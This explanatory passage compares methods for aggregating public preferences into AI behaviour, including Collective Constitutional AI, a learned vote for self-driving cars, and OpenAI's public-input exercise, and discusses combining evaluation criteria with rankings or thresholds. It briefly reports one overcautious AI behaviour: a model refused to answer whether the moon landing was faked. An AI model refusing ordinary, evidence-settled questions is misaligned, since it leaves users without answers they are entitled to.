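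Before training, three researchers merged statements that expressed the same idea so that repetition wouldn't give it more influence. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, used the word "harmless" six times. The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

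Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the model with Anthropic's constitution. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On another measure, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which means that one model won about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this measure harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the table, so it is unclear which model the raters found safer.

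The models differed most clearly in social bias. The test uses questions that don't give enough information to answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

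On political questions, the public model's answers matched the opinions of every US political group less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to take sides, as the public's principles on impartiality would suggest. An evaluator who measured representation by comparing a chatbot's opinions with the public's would therefore have given the model a lower score for following the public's principles.

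None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict, although they think such trade-offs need much more human input.

### A learned vote for self-driving cars

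A system can also learn a separate model of each voter. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It decides which of two groups of people a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail and it cannot avoid both. It would apply only if no technical solution or legal rule settled the matter. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people made 18 million choices between such outcomes.

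The system works in four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate how much weight each voter gives to 23 features, such as the number of victims, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.
3. Average all the voters' weights to get one summary model.
4. In an emergency, choose the outcome with the highest score under the summary model.

Averaging weights isn't the same as counting heads, because a few voters with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

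Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the summary model's top choice would also be a winner under the Borda count, the Copeland rule and most other familiar rules. The proof assumes that each outcome's appeal varies randomly around its average score, by the same amount for every outcome, which makes majority cycles impossible. This assumption rules out cases like the 23 voters for whom three rules picked three different winners. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to other models of preferences. They suggest that a designer could cite the good properties of all these rules to justify a decision. That justification depends on the assumption about voters, which real voters may not meet.

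The summary model picked the same winner as the full set of voter models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging the voter models therefore rarely changes the result, but these figures don't compare the system with the actual voters. In simulations with 20 voters, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. Moral Machine users made about 14 choices each, but the researchers expect many individual errors to cancel out across so many people. They also report a later project on distributing donated food, in which some participants answered as many as 100 questions and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

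### What developers changed after asking the public

OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, the document it already uses to describe how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of an exercise of similar size, whose participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and could all read English.

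Participants in OpenAI's study ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which participants agreed with one another. OpenAI also acknowledges that a different model could interpret the Model Spec differently, which could change the figure.

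Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, OpenAI clarified its position on political content aimed at a broad audience but did not adopt requests about tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

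OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In this one, participants gave opinions that the company was free to reject, which is the lowest level of control a health service could offer its patients.

### The evidence side by side

In the table below, "none reported" means the papers on a method give no evidence about that criterion. Coherent extrapolated volition has no row because nobody has built a system that an evaluator could test.

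| Proposal | Factual correctness | Aggregation fidelity | Representation | Resistance to manipulation | Meta-level procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Public reward models favoured users' mistakes on 30–40% of test prompts | Proof that linear reward models can reverse unanimous preferences | Under strong training, a narrow majority wins every time | Proof that raters can gain by lying | Developers choose the raters and the training method |
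| Nash learning | None reported | Proof that it gives a maximal lottery in simple cases | Under strong training, a narrow majority wins every time | None reported | Developers choose the raters and the training method |
| Constitutional AI | 72.4% on a knowledge test | Not tested for specific principles before 2025 | No public input | None reported | The developer writes the principles |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 72.3% on the same test | Behaviour shifted in the expected direction, but adherence not measured | At least 72.3% agreement in both opinion groups, US adults only | None reported | Researchers chose the sample, score and cut-off |
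| Moral graph elicitation | None reported | 89% thought their value's position fair, but no trained model | 89.1% felt well represented, US adults only | Slogans didn't predict dissatisfaction, but no test of deliberate attacks | Researchers chose the questions and the ranking method |
| Learned vote for vehicles | None reported | 95–98% match with the models of voters, not with the voters | 1.3 million website users who chose to take part | None reported; Fioravanti and colleagues leave it to future work | Researchers chose the features and the averaging |
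| OpenAI's public-input exercise | None reported | About 80% agreement with a model's reading of the rules | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | None reported | OpenAI reviewed the proposals and decided |
| Habermas Machine | Participants receive no information on the subject | Revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight | Minorities had influence on average, without a guarantee | None reported | Developers chose the voting method |
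| Generative social choice | None reported | Guarantee that holds if the language model performs perfectly | 93 of 100 felt mostly or perfectly represented | None reported | Researchers chose the procedure and the number of statements |

RLHF looks worst in the table partly because researchers have studied it most. A method with no reported weaknesses may not have been tested. The learned vote for vehicles, for example, has no reported failures on resistance to manipulation, but it averages voters' weights, and a voter can easily shift an average by exaggerating. Someone who always chooses by a single feature will get a large weight on it.

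The percentages in a column also measure different things. The 89.1% for moral graph elicitation comes from people who had just finished an interview about their own values, while the 93 out of 100 for generative social choice comes from people judging a list of five statements. The gap between these figures doesn't show which method represents people better.

### Why adding up ranks doesn't settle the matter

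Even with complete and comparable scores, an evaluator has to combine them to name the best system. Suppose a health service tests three chatbots. It measures factual correctness as the share of medical questions a chatbot answers correctly, fidelity as the share of cases in which the chatbot's answer matches the promised voting rule, and representation as the share of patients in the worst-served group who feel represented.

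| | Factual correctness | Fidelity | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 91% | 75% | 60% |
| Green | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Blue | 60% | 78% | 85% |

If a chatbot gets two points for coming first on a criterion and one for coming second, all three tie with three points, so the winner depends only on how the criteria are weighted. If factual correctness counts twice, Red wins with 5 points against 4 for Green and 3 for Blue. Green wins if fidelity counts twice, and Blue wins if representation counts twice.

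Ranking the proposals on each criterion and adding up the ranks is the Borda count with criteria in place of voters, and Arrow's theorem applies to it as it does to any method that uses only rankings. Adding or removing a losing option can change the result, as it did when developers added a reworded reply about the scan. Whoever decides which proposals to compare can therefore affect which one ranks first.

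Adding up the percentages instead of the ranks gives Green 228, Red 226 and Blue 223. This accounts for the size of the gaps, but it assumes that one percentage point of medical accuracy is worth the same as one point of representation. Blue therefore finishes only five points behind Green, even though it gets four in ten medical questions wrong.

Arrow's non-dictatorship condition matters less for criteria than for people, because a group has good reason to object if one member decides everything, while nobody is wronged when one criterion does. The health service could rank the chatbots on factual correctness and use the other criteria only to break ties. Red would then beat Green because it scores one percentage point higher on correctness, even though Green scores five points higher on fidelity. If each chatbot answered 500 questions, the margin of error on each score would be more than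 two points, so Red's lead might be due to the choice of questions.

### Minimum thresholds

Another option is to set a minimum for each criterion and reject any system that falls short, as Kazeev and Phan propose for accuracy. If the health service requires 85% on factual correctness, Blue fails, and its high score for representation can't make up for that. Each system's result also depends only on its own scores, so adding a fourth chatbot can't change whether Red passes.

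A threshold can show that no option is good enough, which a ranking can't do. If the service also requires 70% on representation, all three chatbots fail, and the service must improve one of them or do without. Adding up points would have produced a winner or a tie. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a target must satisfy all six of their criteria, but they treat each as a matter of degree and set no minimum, so their list can't show that every option fails.

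Applying thresholds still requires judgement. With a minimum of 85% for factual correctness and 55% for representation, Red and Green both pass, and the service has to choose between them. Red is ahead on two of the three criteria, but Green has the higher total. A sharp cut-off can also make a trivial difference decisive. For example, a minimum of 91% for factual correctness would reject Green and keep Red. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting the margin of error and asking more questions when a score is close to the cut-off.

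The right minimum score on each criterion depends on what the system is for. A chatbot that recommends restaurants can be allowed more factual errors than one that gives medical advice, and a tool that drafts a statement for five colleagues needs less protection against organised fraud than one that sets rules for millions of users. Whoever sets the minimums should do so before seeing any scores, for the same reason that designers should commit to a voting rule before seeing the votes. They should also publish their reasons, because a company could otherwise set every minimum just below its own product's score.

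Evaluators must also decide how to treat an untested criterion. Counting it as a pass would reward developers for not testing. If it counts as a failure until it is tested, none of the nine proposals in the table would yet meet a serious minimum for resistance to manipulation. The health service could still use one of them, but it would first have to run its own attacks on it.
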